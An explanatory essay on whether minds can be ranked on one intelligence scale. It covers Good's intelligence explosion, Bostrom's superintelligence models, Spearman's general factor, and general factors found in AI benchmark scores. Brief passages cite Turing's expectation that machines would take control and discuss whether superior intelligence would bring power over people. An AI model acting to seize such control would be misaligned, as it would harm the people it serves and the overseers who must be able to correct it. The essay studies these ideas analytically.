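# Is intelligence a single dimension? Human genius and the prospect of extreme machine intelligence

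## The idea that all minds can be ranked on one scale

Most people would say that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a mouse, and an adult human more intelligent than a chimpanzee. The single-scale view extends this ranking to every possible mind, holding that all animals, people and machines can be placed, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the "linear model" and reject it, but they find it assumed in much of the writing about where AI is heading.

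At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI systems are less dependable in open-ended research, where nobody can quickly check whether a result is good. Asking whether such a system ranks above or below a human makes sense only if there is a common scale, or something that can serve as one.

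### From Good to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should then expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). His colleague I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition later writers built on. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell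 them how to control it.

Good defines the machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and he mentions no amount of intelligence. His idea of an intelligence explosion introduces the single scale, because only a quantity can grow. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and added that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

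In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws two versions of a single scale of intelligence. The everyday version runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, the range of minds people deal with socially. The wider version starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other a little further to the right, and continues far past both. Yudkowsky places the two humans close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brain designs differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the wider version at the 2006 Singularity Summit and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

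Hofstadter's remark disputes the distances between minds, not their order, and those distances depend on what one chooses to measure. In *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?*, a comment thread on the blog Overcoming Bias, one reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so by Yudkowsky's measure the whole distance from mouse to Einstein is tiny. Another reader did not accept that intelligence is a single quantity. The first comment exposes a weakness in the diagram, though it reads like praise. Similar brain designs can go with very different abilities, so similar design is poor evidence of similar ability.

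The time machines would take to get from average human intelligence to Einstein's depends on how far apart the scale places the two. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) with an invented extension of the IQ scale, warning that IQ does not actually work this way. He supposed that computers gain two points a year. With the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200, they need fifty years to get from one to the other. Alexander then respaced the same minds to reflect how little evolutionary change separates them, putting the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, and computers needed only one year.

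The best-known drawing of the scale is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It shows a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot, Einstein and an AI on a line, under the title "A less anthropomorphic scale?" The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, writing in 2017 in what is now *The Intrinsic Perspective*, took the drawing to assume that intelligence is "effectively a single variable", with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other.

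Much of the book makes a weaker claim than that. A note to the drawing says that it shows one dimension for simplicity, and that a surface in many dimensions would serve as well. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms human beings in "virtually all domains of interest", which rules out a chess program however well it plays. Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster; a collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds; and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thinks there may be no definite ordering of the three by how much each can do through its own direct efforts.

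A single quantity does real work elsewhere in the book, however. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the design effort going into improving it, and *R* ("recalcitrance") is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does all the improving itself and uses all its intelligence to do so, so that *O* = *I*, and *R* stays at a constant *k*. Then *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level, and intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom says the equation is only an illustration, but it is meaningful only if *I* is a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out more generally that a curve of intelligence against time needs an ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis.

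### Three claims in one picture

Alexander's FAQ goes quickly from the invented scale to machines as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. From there it goes to lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people and which people nevertheless keep in zoos. Three claims lie along that route:

1. It is possible to rank minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent.
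2. AI could rank far above people.
3. A high rank brings power, meaning the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including through other people and institutions.

Different evidence bears on each. The first is about how abilities correlate, so test scores are relevant. The second depends on how far intelligence can exceed the human range and whether engineers can build machines that do. The third depends on facts outside the mind in question, such as its resources, its rivals and the institutions around it. Bostrom allows for this when he says that an agent's ability to shape the future depends on its capabilities relative to those of competing agents, as well as on how smart it is in absolute terms.

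Someone can consistently accept the first two claims and deny the third, expecting machines of extraordinary ability that still need money, permission and cooperation. Someone can also deny the first, as the writer Kevin Kelly does, and still worry about a machine that beats everyone at hacking, planning and persuasion but is very bad at many other things. The second claim depends most on the others, because it needs a definition of "above". A single scale would provide one, but a machine could also count as above people if it were better than them at every task.

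### Scalars and profiles

A scalar is a quantity given by one number, such as temperature. Two temperatures are either equal or one is higher, so ranking them doesn't require weighing one factor against another. An ability profile lists how well a person or system does at each of many tasks. The three short profiles below use invented scores out of ten.

| | Arithmetic | Essay writing | Finding the way in a strange town |
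|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Machine | 10 | 8 | 1 |

If Ana is better than Ben at every task, we can rank her above him without deciding which tasks matter most. More generally, one mind dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine amounts to dominance over any human by a wide margin.

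Neither Ana nor the machine dominates the other. Adding up the scores puts Ana ahead by 20 to 19. If essay writing counts double, the machine leads by 27 to 26. Each total is a single number, but the order depends on the choice of weights, which the scores do not determine. The usual picture of AI progress involves a similar choice, since it ranks minds by breadth as well as skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it places a chess program such as Deep Blue below humans, although the program beats them at chess, because humans can do so many other things.

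Bostrom gives examples of people with uneven abilities. Those with congenital amusia, for instance, cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but perform normally in most other respects. He infers that ordinary adults owe some of their talents to specialised circuitry, and not merely to having enough general intelligence.

A single number loses little information about a group whose members are mostly like Ana and Ben, where whoever is better at one task tends to be better at the next. Correlation measures how far this is true of a real group, and to calculate it we first need the standard deviation.

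### What an IQ score means

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for measuring how far a score is from the average. If four people score 40, 40, 60 and 60 on a test, the average is 50 and everyone is ten points away from it, so the SD is 10. Someone who scored 70 would be two SDs above this group's average. When the distances differ, the SD is the square root of the average squared distance.

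Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, one expresses each score as its distance from the average in SDs, multiplies each person's two distances, and averages the products. Say our four people take a second test. If the two who scored one SD below average on the first test do so again, and the two who scored one SD above also do so again, every product is 1 and so is the correlation. If instead one person from each pair scores one SD above average on the second test and the other scores one SD below, two products are 1 and two are −1, so the correlation is zero.

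People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively but imperfectly, and psychologists summarise what the scores have in common as a "general factor". Because the correlations are imperfect, many people can still be strong on one test and weak on another. The correlations also describe only differences within a group. If everybody's score rose by fifty points, every correlation would stay the same, so correlations don't measure how much ability anyone has.

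IQ works in a similar way. Test makers give their test to a large sample of a population, set the sample's average at 100 and its SD at 15, and fit the scores to the normal curve. An IQ of 130 is therefore two SDs above average, and about one person in 44 scores at least that high. About one in 740 reaches 145, and about one in 32,000 reaches 160. Bostrom cites a 1953 study by Anne Roe of sixty-four eminent scientists, whose median ability was three to four SDs above the population norm, equivalent to an IQ between 145 and 160.

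These numbers are positions in a human population, not amounts of anything. A person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of something as a person with an IQ of 70, just as the runner who finishes second in a race has not taken twice as long as the winner. The average of 100 is also a convention. Bostrom notes that measured scores in most populations rose by some three points a decade for about sixty years (the "Flynn effect"), for reasons still in dispute. When publishers update a test, they reset the average to 100, even if people now answer more questions correctly.

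Very high IQ scores also correspond to no position in the human population. If IQs followed the normal curve exactly, the highest among eight billion people would be about 195, which is lower than the 200 that Alexander gave Einstein. Bostrom asks what we would learn if we somehow established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. Taken literally, that score is about 424 standard deviations above average. We would expect to find even one such person only in a population whose size was a number with about 39,000 digits.

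Bostrom says we would have no idea what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do. IQ scores are informative because we know how people with different scores tend to perform: those with an IQ of 130 are more likely than those with 90 to excel at school and to do well in a wide range of demanding jobs. We have no such knowledge about a score of 6,455. The AI might even lack the general intelligence of a normal adult, if it got its score by using special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to existing language models, some of which score above the human average on IQ tests. The link between solving such puzzles and wider competence is, at best, a correlation among humans.

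This is a strong objection to using IQ as the scale for all minds, but it does not rule out a better measure. Bostrom thinks that tests designed for both machines and people may be useful for science. But a superhuman score on one of them would be no better a guide to what the machine could achieve in the world, so Bostrom prefers to list strategically important tasks and ask which of them a system can do.

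### The argument from genius

One common doubt about the third claim is the argument from genius. The argument is that the most intelligent people seldom have exceptional power, so great intelligence does not bring great power, and a machine more intelligent than any of them would not run the world either. Hoel raises the doubt in passing, remarking that an AI with an exceptionally high IQ is only part of the danger, since people with high IQs do not run the world anyway. The argument depends on two premises, one about how ability and power are related among people and the other about how closely a machine would resemble a very clever person.

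## The general factor in human test scores

The main evidence for anything like a single scale of intelligence comes from giving the same people many different mental tests. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys' ranks in different subjects at a preparatory school that mostly trained pupils for Harrow, after adjusting the ranks for age. He also played the boys 48 pairs of tones, asking them to write down which was higher, and got a ranking of their musical ability from the school. All the correlations were positive:

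| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Boys who did well in classics tended to do well in mathematics, and even to be good at hearing small differences in pitch. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, the positive manifold. Hundreds of later studies have found it, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

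Spearman also noticed that the correlations tend to shrink in a regular order. If a single common ability underlies all the scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of the two tests' correlations with that ability. The ratio of a subject's correlation with pitch to its correlation with music should then be the same for every subject. It is 1.05 for classics (0.66 to 0.63), 1.06 for English, 1.14 for French and 0.88 for mathematics, so one common ability fits the table fairly well but not perfectly.

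A bolder claim came from a village school in Berkshire, where Spearman tested how finely 24 children could tell apart tones, shades and weights. The results correlated with ratings of the children's intelligence at only 0.38 on average. Unreliable measurements weaken correlations, so he corrected for how poorly the measures agreed among themselves (0.55 for the ratings of intelligence and 0.25 for the senses):

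0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1

Spearman concluded that what the intellectual measures have in common is also what the sensory measures have in common. With so few children, this conclusion is fragile. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. He thought his law needed a "much vaster corroborative basis". He also worded it cautiously, attributing the correlations to a common function "or group of Functions".

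### Extracting a general factor

Principal components are one way to summarise a table of correlations. The first is a weighted sum of the scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If we express each score as a distance from the average in SDs, each test has a variance (the square of the SD) of 1, and the four have a total variance of 4.

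The four tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could capture any amount of variance just by using bigger weights. Each weight is therefore ½, and the variance of the weighted sum is

(½)² × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The 4 × 1 comes from the variances of the four tests, and the 12 × 0.5 comes from the six pairs of tests, each counted twice. The first component accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. The other three components share the remaining 1.5 equally, so each accounts for 0.5, or 12.5% of the total. These three describe differences between the tests, such as being better at test 1 than at test 2.

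For *n* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Four uncorrelated tests would give 25%, so 62.5% is less impressive than a comparison with zero suggests.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, models only the variation that the tests share. In our example, a single factor that correlates with each test at √0.5 (about 0.71) accounts for every correlation between tests, because √0.5 × √0.5 = 0.5. This factor explains 50% of the variance. The first component explains more because it also includes some variation specific to individual tests. Psychologists call the general factor in mental test scores *g*, and they call a test's correlation with *g* its "*g* loading".

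Whenever all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, one can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity, so finding a general factor shows only that the correlations are positive. The size of the factor is more informative, and they put it at about 40% or 50% of the variance when large samples of people take diverse sets of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives a range of 40–60% and cites work in which the general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. That is good evidence that *g* is not an artifact of the choice of tests.

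Much of the remaining variance is also structured. For instance, scores on vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on mentally rotating shapes. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of separate "primary mental abilities" with no general factor above them, but those abilities also correlated with one another.

Most psychologists now arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy that draws heavily on John Carroll's 1993 survey of decades of factor studies. The hierarchy has *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (the ability to use what one has already learned). Fluid reasoning is so close to *g* that some studies cannot separate them. An article in The Psychologist,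 the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes that the intelligence measured by tests is more than *g*, though *g* is a remarkable part of it. It adds that about half the variance in tested intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80.

Among people, then, a single number captures something real and lasting, and leaves out about half of the variation in test scores.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

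Researchers agree that *g* exists as a statistic but disagree about whether it corresponds to anything in the mind or brain that makes the scores correlate. Krakauer calls the statistic "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause "psychological *g*".

**A single cause.** Spearman later suggested that people differ in a kind of "mental energy". Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g* in the late twentieth century, thought they differ in the speed of their mental operations. A single cause would be a simple explanation of why such different tests correlate, but the main difficulty is that nobody has found one large enough. Kovacs and Conway describe the condition of the brain's white matter, which connects distant regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only 10% of the variance in the general factor. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) reports that brain size correlates with intelligence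 at about 0.4 among adults, which would account for 16%.

**Overlapping samples.** In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, used dice to show that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small independent elements, which he called "bonds", and that each test uses a random sample of them. If there are 100 bonds and each test uses 50, two tests will share 25 on average. Half of what goes into each score then also goes into the other, so the scores correlate at 0.5, as in the worked example. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), the statistician David Bartholomew and colleagues found that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

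Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised several objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although one would expect a narrow test to use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare others, whereas losing a random set of bonds should weaken every ability a little.

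Tredoux defends Spearman differently, arguing that Thomson only restated the idea of general ability. A bond that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of bonds that a test uses plays the same role in the formulas as a *g* loading. Tredoux is largely right about the mathematics, because Thomson's model does contain a general quantity, the total strength of a person's bonds. But this total is not a cause in the way mental speed would be, because two people with quite different bonds can have the same total.

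**Abilities that help one another grow.** Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed their model from ecology. If lakes with cleaner water also had more fish and more plants, few biologists would look for a single hidden "lake quality". They would expect that each of these things helps the others. Mental abilities may work in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. In the model each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at

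*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + *M* × (the sum of all the other abilities)

Here *x*ᵢ is the final level of ability *i*, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and *M* is how strongly each ability helps another.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions. When the limits on the abilities were unrelated and the abilities did not strengthen one another, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they had a common cause, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the results. The same happened when the limits were unrelated but each ability slightly strengthened all the others (*M* = 0.05). In that case, one simulated person could do well because of high limits on memory, and another because of high limits on language.

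The model also explains why tests given to infants barely predict adult scores, since the final levels do not depend on where each ability starts. But to explain why the tests with the highest *g* loadings also tend to be the most heritable, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume weak genetic correlations between the limits, which reintroduces a little of the common cause the model was meant to avoid.

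**Overlapping executive processes.** Kovacs and Conway revived Thomson's idea and named the overlapping elements. Many tests require executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, while fewer require any particular verbal or spatial process. No process is needed for every item on every test, but executive processes are needed so often that the scores all correlate. Verbal tests also share verbal processes, and spatial tests share spatial ones, so the theory, unlike Thomson's model, accounts for the broad abilities in Carroll's hierarchy.

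The theory treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Suppose a puzzle needs both spatial and executive processes, and someone gets the spatial part right 90% of the time but the executive part only 50%. They will solve 45% of such puzzles, and even perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. The theory's weak point is that it does not specify what the executive processes are. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) concede that the original version treated them as a black box.

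If this theory is right, *g* is a result of the correlations, not their cause. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index of many specific abilities, much as a share index summarises prices without setting them.

All four theories predict the positive manifold, and three of them can produce the same correlations of 0.5, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which is true. To choose between them, we need other evidence, such as how abilities develop in children and what happens when part of the brain is damaged.

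Brain damage in one place can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway think that such evidence counts heavily against a general ability that people use in every task. The rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century also varied greatly between tests. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns, rose by as much as 15 points per generation, whereas scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by two or three points in half a century.

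Defenders of *g* can reply that the damage and the gains affect only abilities lower in the hierarchy. They can also say, as Jensen did, that *g* is a property such as speed that affects every part of the brain, rather than an ability. The evidence from brain damage is much weaker against this version, since a person's verbal and spatial systems could be separate and still both run fast or both run slowly.

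On any of these theories, it makes sense to rank people roughly by general ability. But increasing one quantity would improve every ability at once only if they all had a single common cause. If abilities help one another or share many small parts, "more intelligence" is shorthand for many separate improvements.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejects even a rough general ranking of people by intelligence. Since 1983 he has argued that people have several largely independent intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily and interpersonal, and that schools and IQ tests reward only the first two. The theory has been much more popular with teachers than with psychologists who study test scores.

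The most damaging objection to Gardner's theory is that several of his supposedly independent intelligences correlate with one another. Gardner attributes this to the tests' shared format, since nearly all of them require people to handle words and logic on paper. But scores on spatial tests that use blocks, and on reaction-time tests that involve hardly any language or logic, also correlate with IQ. Spearman's pitch test is an early example. Critics add that some of Gardner's intelligences, such as the bodily kind, are what most people would call talents, so part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence".

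Gardner's claim of independence is therefore probably false of the abilities that psychologists have measured, though minds could conceivably work that way. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, as different groups of abilities help each other less, the groups become nearly independent and *g* disappears. People's abilities happen to be linked more strongly than that. Gardner also has good support for saying that one score leaves out a lot, since Carroll's hierarchy implies the same.

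### Do abilities come apart at the top?

In 1927 Spearman reported that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people, and called this the "law of diminishing returns". If he was right, a single number describes people least well at the upper end of the human range, where arguments about superhuman intelligence start.

Kovacs and Conway treat the law as established and cite several studies that found it. They also report that *g* explains less of the variance in nations that score higher on international tests. The correlations between tests have also fallen over time as average scores rose. Ten years earlier, van der Maas and colleagues judged that researchers had not consistently replicated the effect.

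The effect is hard to measure. If a test is too easy for able people, many of them get nearly full marks, and the correlations fall because the test no longer separates them. Selecting people by ability also lowers correlations by itself. If we take only people with exactly the same total score in our four-test example, anyone who does better on one test must do worse on the others overall, so the average correlation falls from 0.5 to −0.33. A fair comparison needs high-scoring and low-scoring groups with an equal spread of ability, and tests that are hard enough for both.

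Kovacs and Conway's theory also gives a reason to expect the law. In the puzzle example, perfecting spatial skill added 5 percentage points for someone who managed the executive part half the time. For someone who manages it 95% of the time, the same improvement adds 9.5 points. Specific skills therefore matter more among people with strong executive processes, so their abilities should correlate less. This makes the law plausible but not certain, and its exact size deserves little weight.

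### Savant syndrome

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which someone with a developmental disability (often autism) or a brain injury has a skill far above their general level of ability. Common examples are playing music by ear, drawing from memory and naming the day of the week for any date. Such cases may seem to refute *g*.

Spearman answered a milder version of this objection in a footnote, remarking that the best musician at the preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually". He pointed out that a correlation is a measured tendency that allows for exceptions and even predicts how common they will be. Suppose musical ability correlates with some other ability at 0.5, and both are normally distributed. Of the people two SDs above average in music, about one in eight will be below average in the other ability, and about one in 3,800 will be at least two SDs below.

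This explains the school's musician, but probably not savants. Savants' skills and disabilities are often extreme and often accompany autism or brain injury, so savants are unlikely to be just extreme cases of the normal pattern. A better explanation is that the usual links between abilities are missing or broken. Kovacs and Conway cite developmental disorders that suggest the same, since they impair spatial abilities and leave some verbal skills intact, or the reverse. Savants are too rare to have much effect on the correlations in a whole population, so they do not refute the positive manifold. But they do show that a brain can have an outstanding skill without high general ability, so abilities that usually go together in humans do not have to.

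### One species, and a limited range

Kovacs and Conway point out that the last survivor of a meteor collision would still have cognitive abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Jensen similarly wrote that one could discover a mental process by observing a single person, but a factor only by observing a number of people.

So a general factor describes differences within the group that was tested. Researchers can also extract one from the scores of AI systems, as Krakauer does, but that factor describes how those systems differ from one another and need not be the same as human *g*.

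The four tests can illustrate the trouble with applying human *g* to other minds. Imagine a woman who scores two SDs above average on all four, and a machine that scores eight SDs above the human average on one and exactly average on the other three. Their totals are the same, so their general scores are too. Suppose a fifth test correlates with each of the others at 0.5 among people. The standard formula for predicting one score from others gives 1.6 SDs above average for both the woman and the machine.

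This prediction is reasonable for the woman because it is based on the results of many other people whose abilities are linked in the same way as hers. The data include nothing like the machine, just as they include nothing like Bostrom's AI with an IQ of 6,455, so the same prediction about the machine is a guess. It might fail the fifth test completely or get every question right, and we can't use human *g* to tell which.

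## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Human test scores don't show how a machine's abilities are related, but we can look at machines' scores. Hundreds of language models have taken the same benchmarks, so researchers can treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, and look for a positive manifold and a general factor, much as Spearman did with schoolboys.

Several research groups have found a general factor in AI benchmark scores, and it is usually stronger than the one in human scores. The groups disagree about what produces it.

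### Stronger correlations than among people

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the test scores of 591 AI models, selected by removing near-copies from a set of 3,862 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The 12 tests covered everyday reasoning, school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects such as ethics and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores.

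Part of this difference comes from measurement. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and a computer does not get tired, so the scores contain little random error. The 12 tests had a typical reliability (how well a test agrees with itself) of 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the subtests in a standard human IQ test at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the human average to between 0.56 and 0.67 but the models' average only to 0.75, which closes roughly half of the gap.

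The AI tests were also narrower. None tested spatial ability, and three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. But even the purely verbal parts of human IQ tests correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four broad abilities below the general factor, like those in Carroll's hierarchy, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or achievement (what the models had learned in training).

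Most of those models were small. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 better-known models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Only 19 models had scores on all five of Krakauer's main benchmarks. Among these, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance.

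*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger and more recent set of scores, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. It had 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Each entry is one model at one setting of how much it reasons before answering. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from the same leaderboard.

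Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a weaker factor. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, close to the human figure. The factor is probably weaker partly because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include tests of vision and of operating a computer. Many models had no scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

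| | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human studies | People | Varied | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% |

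These percentages are only roughly comparable, because some describe principal components and others describe factors, which usually give slightly lower percentages. Krakauer's 90% also comes from very few models and benchmarks.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another only slightly better than it predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark.

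### One factor or several?

Other studies report more than one factor. According to Zhu's survey, Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also describes three, including quantitative reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions, but the researchers chose that number because it gave stable and interpretable results.

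The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for deciding which ones are real. Maimon and colleagues used a lenient rule, which keeps any component that captures more variance than a single test has by itself. Krakauer and Zhu both used a stricter rule called parallel analysis, which keeps only components larger than those that usually appear in random data of the same size, and only one factor passed.

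The number of factors found also depends on the number of models tested. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle and found five factors. In a sample that large, even a weak second factor can be distinguished from chance. In Zhu's sample of 96 models, a second component had to capture at least 1.57 times the variance of a single test to count, and it captured only 0.91 times. So it is more useful to ask how much the extra factors matter than how many there are.

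Zhu measured this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. For the four work-like benchmarks, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The plain average did better than three factors with another family of statistical methods, but those methods predicted less well overall. The extra factors seem to add a little information.

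Epoch AI also found a second component, though it was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch named the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on long computer tasks.

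Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then began to break up. In late 2024, companies began releasing "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among the reasoning-era models that followed.

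The last figure comes from only four models. In Krakauer's simulations, unrelated scores for seven models give a first component that explains 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. The earlier drop compares eight models with seven, so it could easily be chance too. Zhu's much larger sample, from nearly two years into the reasoning era, still has one dominant factor, so the general factor has probably persisted.

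Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs, such as knowledge against coding, but the arithmetic alone would produce this average. The first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so subtracting it is much like comparing models with the same total score. As in the earlier example of people taking four tests, this forces the average correlation to be negative, at about −0.25 for five benchmarks. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with simple programming.

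A single factor is much worse at explaining scores on tests of how models behave. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests, and it was almost unrelated to another that included a test of truthfulness. By contrast, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in the creativity scores of 83 models across six domains. The general factor seems to cover many kinds of competence, but a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

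### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts all models on one scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. This is difficult because developers move on to harder benchmarks once most new models score close to 100% on the current ones, so an old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that links a model's capability to its expected score. In its simplest form, the curve is

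expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two invented benchmarks, both with *a* = 0.1, show how this works:

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (*D* = 140) | Harder benchmark (*D* = 170) |
|---|---|---|
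| 130 | 27% | 2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 170 | 95% | 50% |
| 190 | 99% | 88% |

The easier benchmark separates the two weaker models well but barely distinguishes the two strongest, and the harder one does the opposite. If some models take both, their scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare models that have taken only one.

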